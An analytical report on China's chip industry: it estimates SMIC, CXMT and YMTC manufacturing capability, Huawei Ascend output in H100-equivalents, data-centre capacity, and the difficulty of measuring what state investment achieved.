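A DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, in one exposure. N+3 has wires at less than half that distance. SMIC makes them with a technique called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The fab prints a row of temporary strips 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the strips' sides.
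3. It removes the strips, which leaves two thin walls for each one, 40 nm apart.
4. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Repeating the coating and etching on the walls produces four lines for each original strip. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, starting with strips 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart. SMIC's lowest wires also appear to need this quadruple patterning, whereas double patterning is enough for those wires on TSMC's N6.

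Small errors accumulate with each round. If the temporary strips are slightly too wide, the gaps between the final lines alternate between wide and narrow. The fab also needs extra masks to cut the lines where the design needs breaks, and every mask has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wires, and perhaps two, so Ahmad and Wagner expect the step from N+3 to N+4 to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

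Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished and packaged Ascend processors. TSMC takes about three months on similar processes. Once a production line is full, a longer cycle doesn't reduce its monthly output, but it ties up more wafers. A line that finishes 20,000 wafers a month has about 160,000 in progress at SMIC's speed, compared with 60,000 at TSMC's.

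The long cycle also slows learning. If engineers had to wait for finished chips to see whether a change worked, SMIC could complete one and a half rounds of improvement a year and TSMC four. In practice, engineers can test partly finished wafers, so the difference is smaller.

### Why AI chips suffer most from defects

The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random and that one defect ruins a die. The share of dies that work is then

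Y = exp(−DA),

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. This is an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields. It implies

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 mm² = 0.0026 per mm²,

or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. For an AI die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, the yield is exp(−0.0026 × 800), or about 12%.

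The next table applies the formula to four dies. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², and the table does not account for partial dies lost at the edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Working dies per wafer | Yield at 0.10 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | 361 | 87% |
| One of two in the Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 62 | 67% |
| One of two in the Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 19 | 51% |
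| Very large AI die | 800 | 12% | 11 | 45% |

A wafer therefore produces about 30 times as many working phone chips as very large AI dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say this made phone processors more profitable and was one reason SMIC used relatively little of its advanced capacity for AI chips.

The formula also explains why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 mm², many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, uses dies of about 400 mm². At the assumed defect rate, a wafer provides enough working dies for 31 of the newer chips but only 9 of the older ones. Each newer chip contains less silicon, but the wafer still provides twice as much working silicon in total.

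Yields for AI chips are probably higher than the formula's estimates, because defects tend to cluster, leaving more dies without any, and designers can switch off a damaged core and sell the rest of the chip. The comparison between large and small dies should still hold, so yields of AI chips should improve the most as manufacturers gain experience and reduce defects. If SMIC reduced its defect rate to 0.10 per square centimetre, it would get about a quarter more working phone chips from a wafer and 3.6 times as many working dies of the largest AI chips.

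*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes many chip designers competing for that capacity. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 process technology to the Hua Hong group. A second producer would make the supply harder to cut off but would split production experience between two companies.

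### CXMT's DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Patel and colleagues put it only a couple of years behind its rivals in shipping DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. But CXMT is further behind in density. Ahmad and Wagner examined CXMT memory packaged in late 2025 and found that its density roughly matched a generation that the leading companies introduced around 2019 and 2020, so CXMT needs more silicon than its rivals to make chips that meet the same standard.

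The company is still improving its process. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reports that the company now mass-produces DRAM with high-k materials, insulators that limit current leakage as transistors shrink.

HBM is much harder for CXMT to make. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in many of Nvidia's recent chips. Two months later, two people familiar with the work told Reuters that only 20–30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of the year anyway, because Chinese AI chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

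In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3 in 2022 and of HBM3E in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts mass production at CXMT in 2027 at the earliest. That would put CXMT three years behind SK Hynix by product name and about five years behind by performance. The performance lag would be roughly four years if CXMT's limited production in 2026 counts. Samsung is already selling the next generation, HBM4.

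Stacking magnifies small weaknesses in manufacturing. If each layer is good with probability s, and one bad layer ruins the stack, a stack of n layers works with probability sⁿ. With 12 layers, a success rate of 97% per layer gives a yield of 69%, while 90% per layer gives 28%. These yields are close to those reported for SK Hynix and CXMT. The real causes are certainly more complicated, and Reuters does not give the number of layers in CXMT's stacks, but the gap in skill at each step could be much smaller than the gap in yield suggests.

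CXMT has to start between 333 and 500 stacks to deliver 100 working ones, while SK Hynix has to start about 143. One of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products, which is unsurprising at these yields.

### Flash memory, packaging and mature chips

Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, is the area where a Chinese company has come closest to the industry leaders. YMTC shipped 16.5% of the world's flash in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint data reported in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (Kwon, 2026). It ranked fifth by revenue because it sells less of the expensive storage used in servers. According to Li, YMTC's products use a more advanced mix of layers than SK Hynix's.

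YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then joins the two, a method it calls Xtacking. The joining step, hybrid bonding, presses copper pads on the two wafers together without solder, which allows far more connections in the same area. Using separate wafers lets YMTC choose the best process for each. Kwon credits Xtacking with helping YMTC add layers using the equipment it already has.

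Radar Digital's *SK Hynix and Samsung license YMTC technology, says Nikkei* relays a Japanese press report that SK Hynix has followed Samsung in licensing YMTC's bonding patents, which are useful for flash with more than 400 layers. The companies had not confirmed the terms. If the report is right, the deals are stronger evidence of technical quality than market share is, since rivals rarely pay for patents they could do without.

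Chinese packaging companies are also fairly strong, after decades of assembling chips for foreign customers. Some of their knowledge came from acquisitions. JCET bought STATS ChipPAC of Singapore in 2015, and Tongfu bought control of two packaging plants from the American chip designer AMD a year later. Patel and colleagues found that both companies were building capacity to stack CXMT's memory into HBM.

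The lag in packaging is harder to estimate. AMD began selling an AI processor with two large dies and HBM in one package in 2021, and Huawei began shipping the similar 910C in quantity in 2025, which suggests a lag of three to four years. TSMC is moving to much larger packages and plans to fit 14 times the area of the largest printable die into one by 2028. Failed assemblies cost more as packages grow, so Chinese packagers will need high yields as well as the right machines.

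Mature chips need none of this. SMIC became the world's third-largest foundry in the second quarter of 2026, with 5.4% of the market, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli SMIC çip üretiminde dünya üçüncüsü oldu*. Its revenue reached a record US$3.19 billion the following quarter. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the better-than-expected result to "AI-related" demand for power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers. Data centres need many of these chips, but the chips don't train or run the models, so SMIC's strong AI-related sales are poor evidence about its output of AI processors.

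### Equipment and lithography

Nearly all these results depend on imported machines. Patel and colleagues note that ASML could still legally sell some SMIC facilities a DUV machine capable of 7 nm production. They also found that Chinese companies buy years' worth of tools in the months after the United States announces new controls and before the Netherlands and Japan adopt matching rules, which they don't always do. SMIC's current capabilities therefore differ from those it would have if foreign companies stopped selling and servicing equipment.

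Chinese toolmakers are most capable in etching, deposition and polishing. AMEC has said for years that leading foreign foundries use its etching machines on 5 nm production lines. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. SiCarrier, a toolmaker created by Huawei, has raised US$2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues describe its purpose as copying foreign machines. A newly unveiled machine may not be ready for production, because fabs need it to run for months with few faults, and toolmakers usually learn how to achieve that from customers who already use the machine.

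Chinese lithography machines are far behind. Shanghai's SMEE, the oldest Chinese company in the field, has established machines for 90 nm chips, and its 28 nm model has been expected since about 2020. In September 2025 the press reported that SMIC was testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to SiCarrier. Analysts compared it with a model that ASML launched in 2008. SMIC was starting with 28 nm chips, though such a machine might eventually print 7 nm chips with repeated patterning.

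China's work on an EUV machine has gone further than many expected. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen, built by a team that included former ASML engineers. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV for volume production until 2019. Chinese engineers should be faster because they know the method works, but they still have to match the precision of ASML's German optics and keep the light source running continuously. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines to make a difference before 2030.

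Chinese design software is somewhere in between. Huawei has shipped several phone processors on N+2 and N+3 without access to current American tools. But Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard circuit cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's N6 customers can mix a compact set with a faster one. They think this probably reflects SMIC's smaller customer base and more limited software.

### Self-sufficiency targets

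Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, called for domestic sources to supply 40% of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The targets covered many industries, but officials and journalists soon applied the same percentages to chips.

China missed the first target by a wide margin. The market research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China made chips worth 15.9% of the country's chip market in 2020. Chinese-owned companies accounted for only 5.9%, and the rest came from the Chinese factories of foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. In 2022 IC Insights forecast that the total share would reach 21.2% in 2026. That may be too low, because Chinese memory makers have grown quickly since then, but China almost certainly could not have reached 70% in 2025 on either measure.

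Official statistics can make Chinese chipmaking look much stronger. People's Daily puts China's chip sales in 2025 at 1.73 trillion yuan, or about US$241 billion. Such totals add up the revenue of designers, foundries and packagers, so a chip that a designer sells for 100 yuan after paying a foundry 40 and a packager 10 counts as 150 yuan of sales. Dividing the total by the size of China's chip market would therefore overstate self-sufficiency. Export figures are also misleading, because they include the output of foreign-owned factories and chips that Chinese plants only packaged.

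A self-sufficiency rate can also rise without an increase in production. If a country that uses 100 AI chips and makes 30 of them loses access to the other 70, its self-sufficiency rises from 30% to 100% while its supply falls by 70%. Something like this has been happening in AI processors. Tom's Hardware, in its article on Huawei's revenue, quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that Nvidia's share in China had dropped to zero. The share of AI chips that come from Chinese companies will therefore look high whether or not those companies make many.

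The state did better on a technical target. Its 2014 guidelines for the chip industry, issued alongside the creation of the Big Fund, called for volume production at 16 or 14 nm by 2020. SMIC began 14 nm production in late 2019, although in small quantities. The guidelines also set a target for packaging to reach a leading international level by 2020, and packaging was roughly the right part of the industry to be optimistic about. The headline targets that People's Daily reports for 2030 cover the electronics industry's revenue and research spending, so they are a poor guide to the share of chips China makes for itself.

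### Why some layers advanced further

The funding each layer received does not explain the pattern well. Packaging did well with only about a tenth of Phase I's money. Equipment received even less, which may have contributed to the delay in lithography, but that money also helped companies that now make competent etching and deposition machines.

Access to foreign tools fits the evidence better. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by adding layers, so they depend more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Epoch AI's survey of bonding equipment found that export controls do not cover the machines that align and join wafers, and cover most other stacking tools lightly or not at all. Fabs making mature chips can buy the DUV machines they need. In advanced logic, SMIC has to work around the lack of a machine that only ASML makes, and its progress has been slow and its yields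 low.

The access view explains HBM less well. Controls restrict some of the tools that make the vertical connections through each die, but Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had stockpiled equipment and could still buy leading machines for this step from Japan. Lack of experience is at least as good an explanation, since CXMT began developing HBM3E around 2024, while SK Hynix produced its first HBM in 2013. That supports the learning view, as does SMIC's move from N+2 to N+3 after the controls of 2022. But the evidence from SMIC covers only density, and nobody outside the company knows how much its yields and costs improved.

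Even with equal access and experience, a newcomer would probably succeed in flash memory before AI processors. Memory consists of millions of identical cells, so manufacturers can include spares to replace any that fail. Defects are harder to work around in a large processor.

The argument that China's state investment in chips was wasted is weakest on technology. YMTC began as part of the badly run Unigroup and still became one of the best flash memory makers in the world. Its success is evidence against the stronger claim that officials and state-backed managers mostly produce companies that look impressive but can't compete. It doesn't show that the money was well spent, because the full cost is unknown and another company might have achieved the same for less.

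CXMT's HBM yield should help separate the other two explanations, inexperience and missing tools. If the yield rises from 20–30% towards SK Hynix's 70% on the machines CXMT already owns, inexperience was the main obstacle. If it stalls well below 70% even as CXMT makes more stacks, the missing tools probably matter more.

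## How much AI compute China's chip programme has produced

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and is on course to make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a little under 4% of the compute Nvidia is likely to ship that year. More than two fifths of Huawei's 2026 compute relies on foreign memory, and TSMC made the logic dies for many of the earlier chips, so China's own factories account for less than these totals.

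### From chips to compute

Nvidia's expected output for 2026, 5.9 million chips, is only about four times Huawei's. But the average Nvidia chip provides 3.9 H100-equivalents and the average Ascend 0.59, so each Nvidia chip is 6.6 times as powerful on paper. The two gaps multiply:

3.9 times as many chips × 6.6 times the compute per chip ≈ 26 times the compute.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, rounds this to 25. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips like its current ones each year to match Nvidia.

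The average Ascend has become weaker, measured in H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 Ascends for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents each. If the rest were 910Bs, worth about a third of an H100 each, the year's output was roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips therefore rose by nearly 90% in 2026 but compute rose by only 60%, because the newer Ascend 950, which has smaller dies, is worth only about half an H100. This comparison slightly understates the 950's relative performance, because the 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed instead.

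Epoch AI worked out the 2026 figure from the memory available to Huawei. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes, and that the chips it made up to the end of 2025 would have used 122 million, allowing for the loss of one chip in five during packaging. A 910C needs 128 gigabytes, so the remaining 45 million were enough for

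45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 ≈ 280,000 chips.

Illicit supplies in 2025 left enough of the memory stockpile unused for another 150,000, bringing the total to 430,000. Epoch AI made similar estimates for Huawei's other sources of memory and added them up.

The total could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand chips. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for one model. The comparison with Nvidia is more certain, since even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's figure is only 6% of Nvidia's, a 17-fold gap. Weak demand doesn't explain the gap, as *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips for its customers.

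### Where the dies and the memory came from

The next table divides the 2026 output by type of memory. The compute column assumes 0.76 H100-equivalents for a 910C and about 0.5 for either version of the 950. The column adds up to 870,000 rather than 880,000 because of rounding.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
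| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 16% of the chips have Chinese HBM. About 15% (the 80,000 950DTs in the last row and the extra 150,000 910Cs) use illicit foreign HBM, though Epoch AI calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

Huawei probably made slightly fewer chips with HBM in 2026 (750,000) than in 2025 (about 800,000). All the growth in its chip output came from the 950PR, which has no HBM. The 950PR's memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so Huawei sells it mainly for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but doesn't need memory as fast as writing the answer does. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They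 were roughly right about chips with HBM but did not expect Huawei to make so many without it.

Foreign components were even more important in 2024 and 2025. Nearly all the HBM was foreign. Huawei also received more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, by Patel and colleagues' count. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the 2025 chips needed about 1.5 million dies. The 507,000 chips made in 2024, mostly 910Bs, needed at most about 760,000. TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years, even if a fifth were lost in packaging. SMIC also made Ascend dies, but it is unclear how many finished chips contained them.

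The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is the most important number for judging self-sufficiency, but also one of the least certain. CXMT was expanding its HBM lines quickly during 2026, so the estimate depends heavily on how early in the year the new capacity started production and how long a wafer takes to become a finished chip. Epoch AI's assumptions about both cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Even so, 240,000 may be too high, because the 950DT was due only in the last quarter of the year and CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E in October. To reach 240,000, CXMT would probably have had to make a lot of older HBM3 first.

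### How much the state can claim

The Big Fund has invested in both SMIC and CXMT. If SMIC made all the dies for the 950s and Chinese companies made the 950PR's memory, then Chinese factories supplied the main parts of about 990,000 chips in 2026. These are worth 500,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 2% of Nvidia's output. SMIC also deserves some credit for the 910Cs that contain its dies. Before 2026, the number of chips whose main parts all came from Chinese factories was probably close to zero, because the chips used foreign HBM.

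This is an upper limit on what state investment in Chinese factories produced, because Huawei designed the chips, the fabs run largely on imported machines, and SMIC and CXMT had other sources of money. Dividing the Big Fund's budget by 500,000 would give a meaningless cost per unit of compute, because most of the money went to things other than AI chips. Even the relevant investments are hard to trace. Patel and colleagues say Phase III put US$2 billion into CXMT, but that sum matches the 14.56 billion yuan that the Big Fund put into a sister company of CXMT in 2023, before Phase III existed.

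### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei's Chinese competitors have sold nearly as many AI chips as Huawei, but those chips provide much less compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the sales of ten Chinese chip designers through roughly the end of 2025.

| Designer | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
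| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 36,700 |

China's chip programme has produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents of AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of it. The other nine companies' chips average about a sixth of an H100 each. Together, the ten companies have sold less than 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the world's leading designers have delivered.

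Cambricon, an independent company whose chips ByteDance favours, was growing fastest at the end of the period these figures cover. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it shipped 142,000 chips in 2025, which would be most of the chips it had ever sold. That is about 37,000 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of Huawei's output for the year. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that both companies were likely to take a much larger share of the Chinese AI server market in 2026.

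Cambricon's market share can grow without much growth in the total, however, because it competes with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. The remaining quarter would be enough for about 70,000 chips like the 950DT, shared among all the other designers. They may have foreign HBM in stock, and some of their chips use other kinds of memory, but they will not have added much compute in 2026 with Chinese HBM.

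### How the chips perform in use

Huawei compensates for weak chips partly by linking more of them. Each 910C in its 384-chip system is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell, but the whole system is about 1.8 times as fast as a rack of 72 Blackwells, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed, which is useful for models too large for an ordinary eight-chip server. Linking the chips doesn't add to the country's compute, though, because the 384 chips are worth about 290 H100-equivalents either way.

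Cunningham estimates that it takes about two Ascend chips to match the memory of one Nvidia GB300, three to five to match its arithmetic speed or its speed at inference (running a trained model for users), and eight to ten to replace it in training a frontier model. Inference suits the Ascend 950DT because its memory is fairly fast. Training depends more on arithmetic, and thousands of chips have to exchange results continually, so one slow or broken machine can delay the rest.

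These ratios come mainly from an engineering model rather than side-by-side tests. If they held for everything the two companies make in 2026, the 26-fold gap would be about 16-fold for inference and 40- to 50-fold for training. The inference figure understates the gap, because half of Huawei's 2026 chips have the slower memory.

Ascend chips lag Nvidia's more on some measures than on others. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per word generated as a GB300, and a third as much as a 910C. Epoch AI assumes a price of US$20,000 for a 950DT and US$40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

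Poor software widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. The best-known example is DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips.

Inference has gone much better. In early December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the average request had about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input. The first token of the answer typically arrived after 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second.

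That speed depended on caching. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in a cache, where DeepSeek keeps the results of earlier calculations, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 of the 98,000 tokens in each request. The test was realistic for long conversations with AI agents, which repeat most of their input, but a service with less repetition would be slower. The figures are speeds for a single user, so they don't show how many chips DeepSeek needed.

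Still, a leading Chinese developer now relies on Ascend chips for part of a commercial service, which is stronger evidence than any specification. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, told the newspaper that moving inference to Chinese chips could free more powerful chips for developing the next models.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

The strongest claim of training entirely on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI. It said in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic processors. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. The computing work in a training run is roughly

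6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data.

LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its processors had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests that Meituan used the 910B or something similar. If 50,000 of these ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, as Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, and lost some time to failures, the run would take about 33 days.

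Meituan's claim is therefore believable, although nobody outside the company can confirm it. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model after an error, which would be impressive on a cluster of this size. In independent tests, LongCat performs well below the best models and about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Fifty thousand 910Bs provide about as much compute as 17,000 H100s, which is less than 2% of what Chinese designers had sold by the end of 2025. China clearly has enough domestic chips for a run like LongCat's. It has more trouble finding enough for the experiments beforehand and for serving the finished model to millions of people, while other companies want the same chips. Huawei also used TSMC dies and foreign HBM in some of its chips, including the 910B. If Meituan trained LongCat on 910Bs, the chips were designed in China but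 probably not made entirely there.

Reports about DeepSeek's V4 are weaker evidence. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but this could mean fine-tuning or generating training data rather than pretraining, which takes the most computing. Cunningham found no evidence that V4 was pretrained on Huawei chips, and thinks DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

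### Official totals

The Chinese government publishes much larger numbers. At the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million petaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity at 16-bit precision, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). An H100 delivers 0.989 petaflops, so that equals about 1.9 million H100s, twice what all Chinese designers had sold by the end of 2025.

The official total seems roughly right for all AI chips in China, foreign and domestic. ChinaTalk's independent count is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. But foreign chips provide about half of that compute, so the official total is a poor measure of what the chip programme has produced.

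Regional totals are harder to interpret because they often don't specify the precision. Hu and Ma (2026) reported in China Daily that Qingyang, a city in the north-western province of Gansu, had passed 100,000 petaflops by the end of 2025. This would be about 101,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, but about 51,000 at 8-bit, where an H100 is twice as fast.

None of these totals shows how much capacity is in use. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from China's industry ministry (MIIT), set national computing targets for each year from 2023 to 2025, which gave officials a reason to install capacity even without customers. CGTN reports that a national platform for monitoring and dispatching work has connected about 72% of the total, but connected chips may still be idle. Chips from different companies also run on different software, which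 makes them hard to combine to train one model.

### Idle centres and the shortage that followed

Many of the state's early AI data centres stood nearly empty. In The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024), Helen Fang of HSBC explained that some government-backed companies had built theirs far from the big cities or too small for most customers. An MIT Technology Review investigation, reported by TechSpot, counted more than 500 new projects announced in 2023 and 2024 and at least 150 finished by the end of 2024. AIwire (2025), drawing on the same investigation, repeated a claim from Chinese media that up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused.

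Reuters then reported that many centres were running at 20–30% of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports state spending on data centres of US$3.4 billion in 2024 and about half that so far in 2025. A project manager quoted in W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* said that investors and local governments built on speculation, expecting the state and its companies to become customers. One would expect this kind of waste from officials who are rewarded for announcing projects. However, the most widely repeated figures come from only two investigations, neither of which surveyed all Chinese data centres.

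Local governments and companies soon began to cut back, cancelling more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission reviewed the sector and restricted new building, and the government planned a national network through which idle data centres could sell their capacity.

By 2026 demand had grown so much that China was short of AI computing. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centres and found high vacancy despite a shortage of AI capacity. Much of the industry had built for small customers, while AI companies want large sites with a lot of power. An empty data hall wastes much less than an idle cluster because it may contain no chips. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made US$20 billion in capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, about six times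 what the state had spent on data centres in all of 2024.

The newer sites tend to have customers before they are built. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts. Its developer is building it to order for two internet companies, and the first 120 megawatts took less than a year to build.

Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes some local governments still using subsidies and special bonds to pay for computing centres that they expect to replace lost property income. Trivium China (2026) doubts that the provinces' expansion plans are consistent with the central government's repeated warnings to local governments against wasteful building.

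### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

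They made the estimate mainly from satellite images:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat these could remove, which gives the power available for computers.
2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and blurred colours where a fan was turning.
3. They worked out which Ascends were on sale four months before each building opened, and how many the power would support.

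To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding area. Three buildings were running by August 2026, with an estimated 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 combined. Horinger isn't a fully Chinese system, because its 910C chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory.

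Electricity and construction don't seem to be limiting Horinger's size. Its first two AI buildings were structurally almost complete in February 2025, but one did not begin operating until May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, though the cooling equipment was also late. Even in August 2026, with a third building running, Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910Cs available by then. Most of Huawei's chips are therefore elsewhere, where a single training run can't easily use them together.

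## Whether state money caused the progress

Chinese factories supplied the main parts of AI chips worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, but some of those chips would exist even if the state had never invested. Economists call the rest the additionality of the state's money. If SMIC makes 100 chips with the Big Fund as a shareholder and would have made 60 without it, the additionality is 40. Analysts can count the 100 but have to estimate the 60. That is unusually hard here because the fund chose companies it expected to grow, and American export controls pushed Chinese customers towards the same companies just as the money increased.

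### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the companies a fund backs had an average of 20 patents a year before the investment and 50 afterwards. The increase of 30 includes the effect of everything else that changed in those years, such as demand for electronics. Researchers therefore usually subtract the change at companies the fund did not back, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (funded after − funded before) − (others after − others before).

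If funded companies went from 20 patents to 50 and other companies went from 10 to 25, the estimated effect is 30 − 15 = 15 patents. But both groups multiplied their patents by 2.5, so a researcher who measured percentage growth would find no effect. This comparison works only if the two groups would have grown alike without the money, by whichever measure of growth the researcher uses. Checking whether they grew alike in earlier years helps, but not if a company's prospects improved shortly before the fund chose it.

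A fund manager's job is to find companies whose prospects are improving. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* argues that working with professional managers helps the state identify high-growth companies, which makes government venture capital more selective than ordinary subsidies. This may well be better policy, but it makes it harder to tell whether state money caused the growth, because the better the managers are at choosing, the more of that growth might have happened anyway.

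Branstetter and colleagues describe conflicting evaluations of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology companies. One team matched companies that won grants with similar ones that didn't, and found that the grants increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Another team used the programme's internal records to compare applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it (a regression discontinuity design), and found no improvement in companies' survival, patenting or ability to raise venture capital. The second design is more convincing because applicants near the cut-off differ in little except whether they won a grant, but it doesn't measure the effect on the strongest applicants. The Big Fund doesn't appear to publish scores or a list of the companies it turned down, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for its investments.

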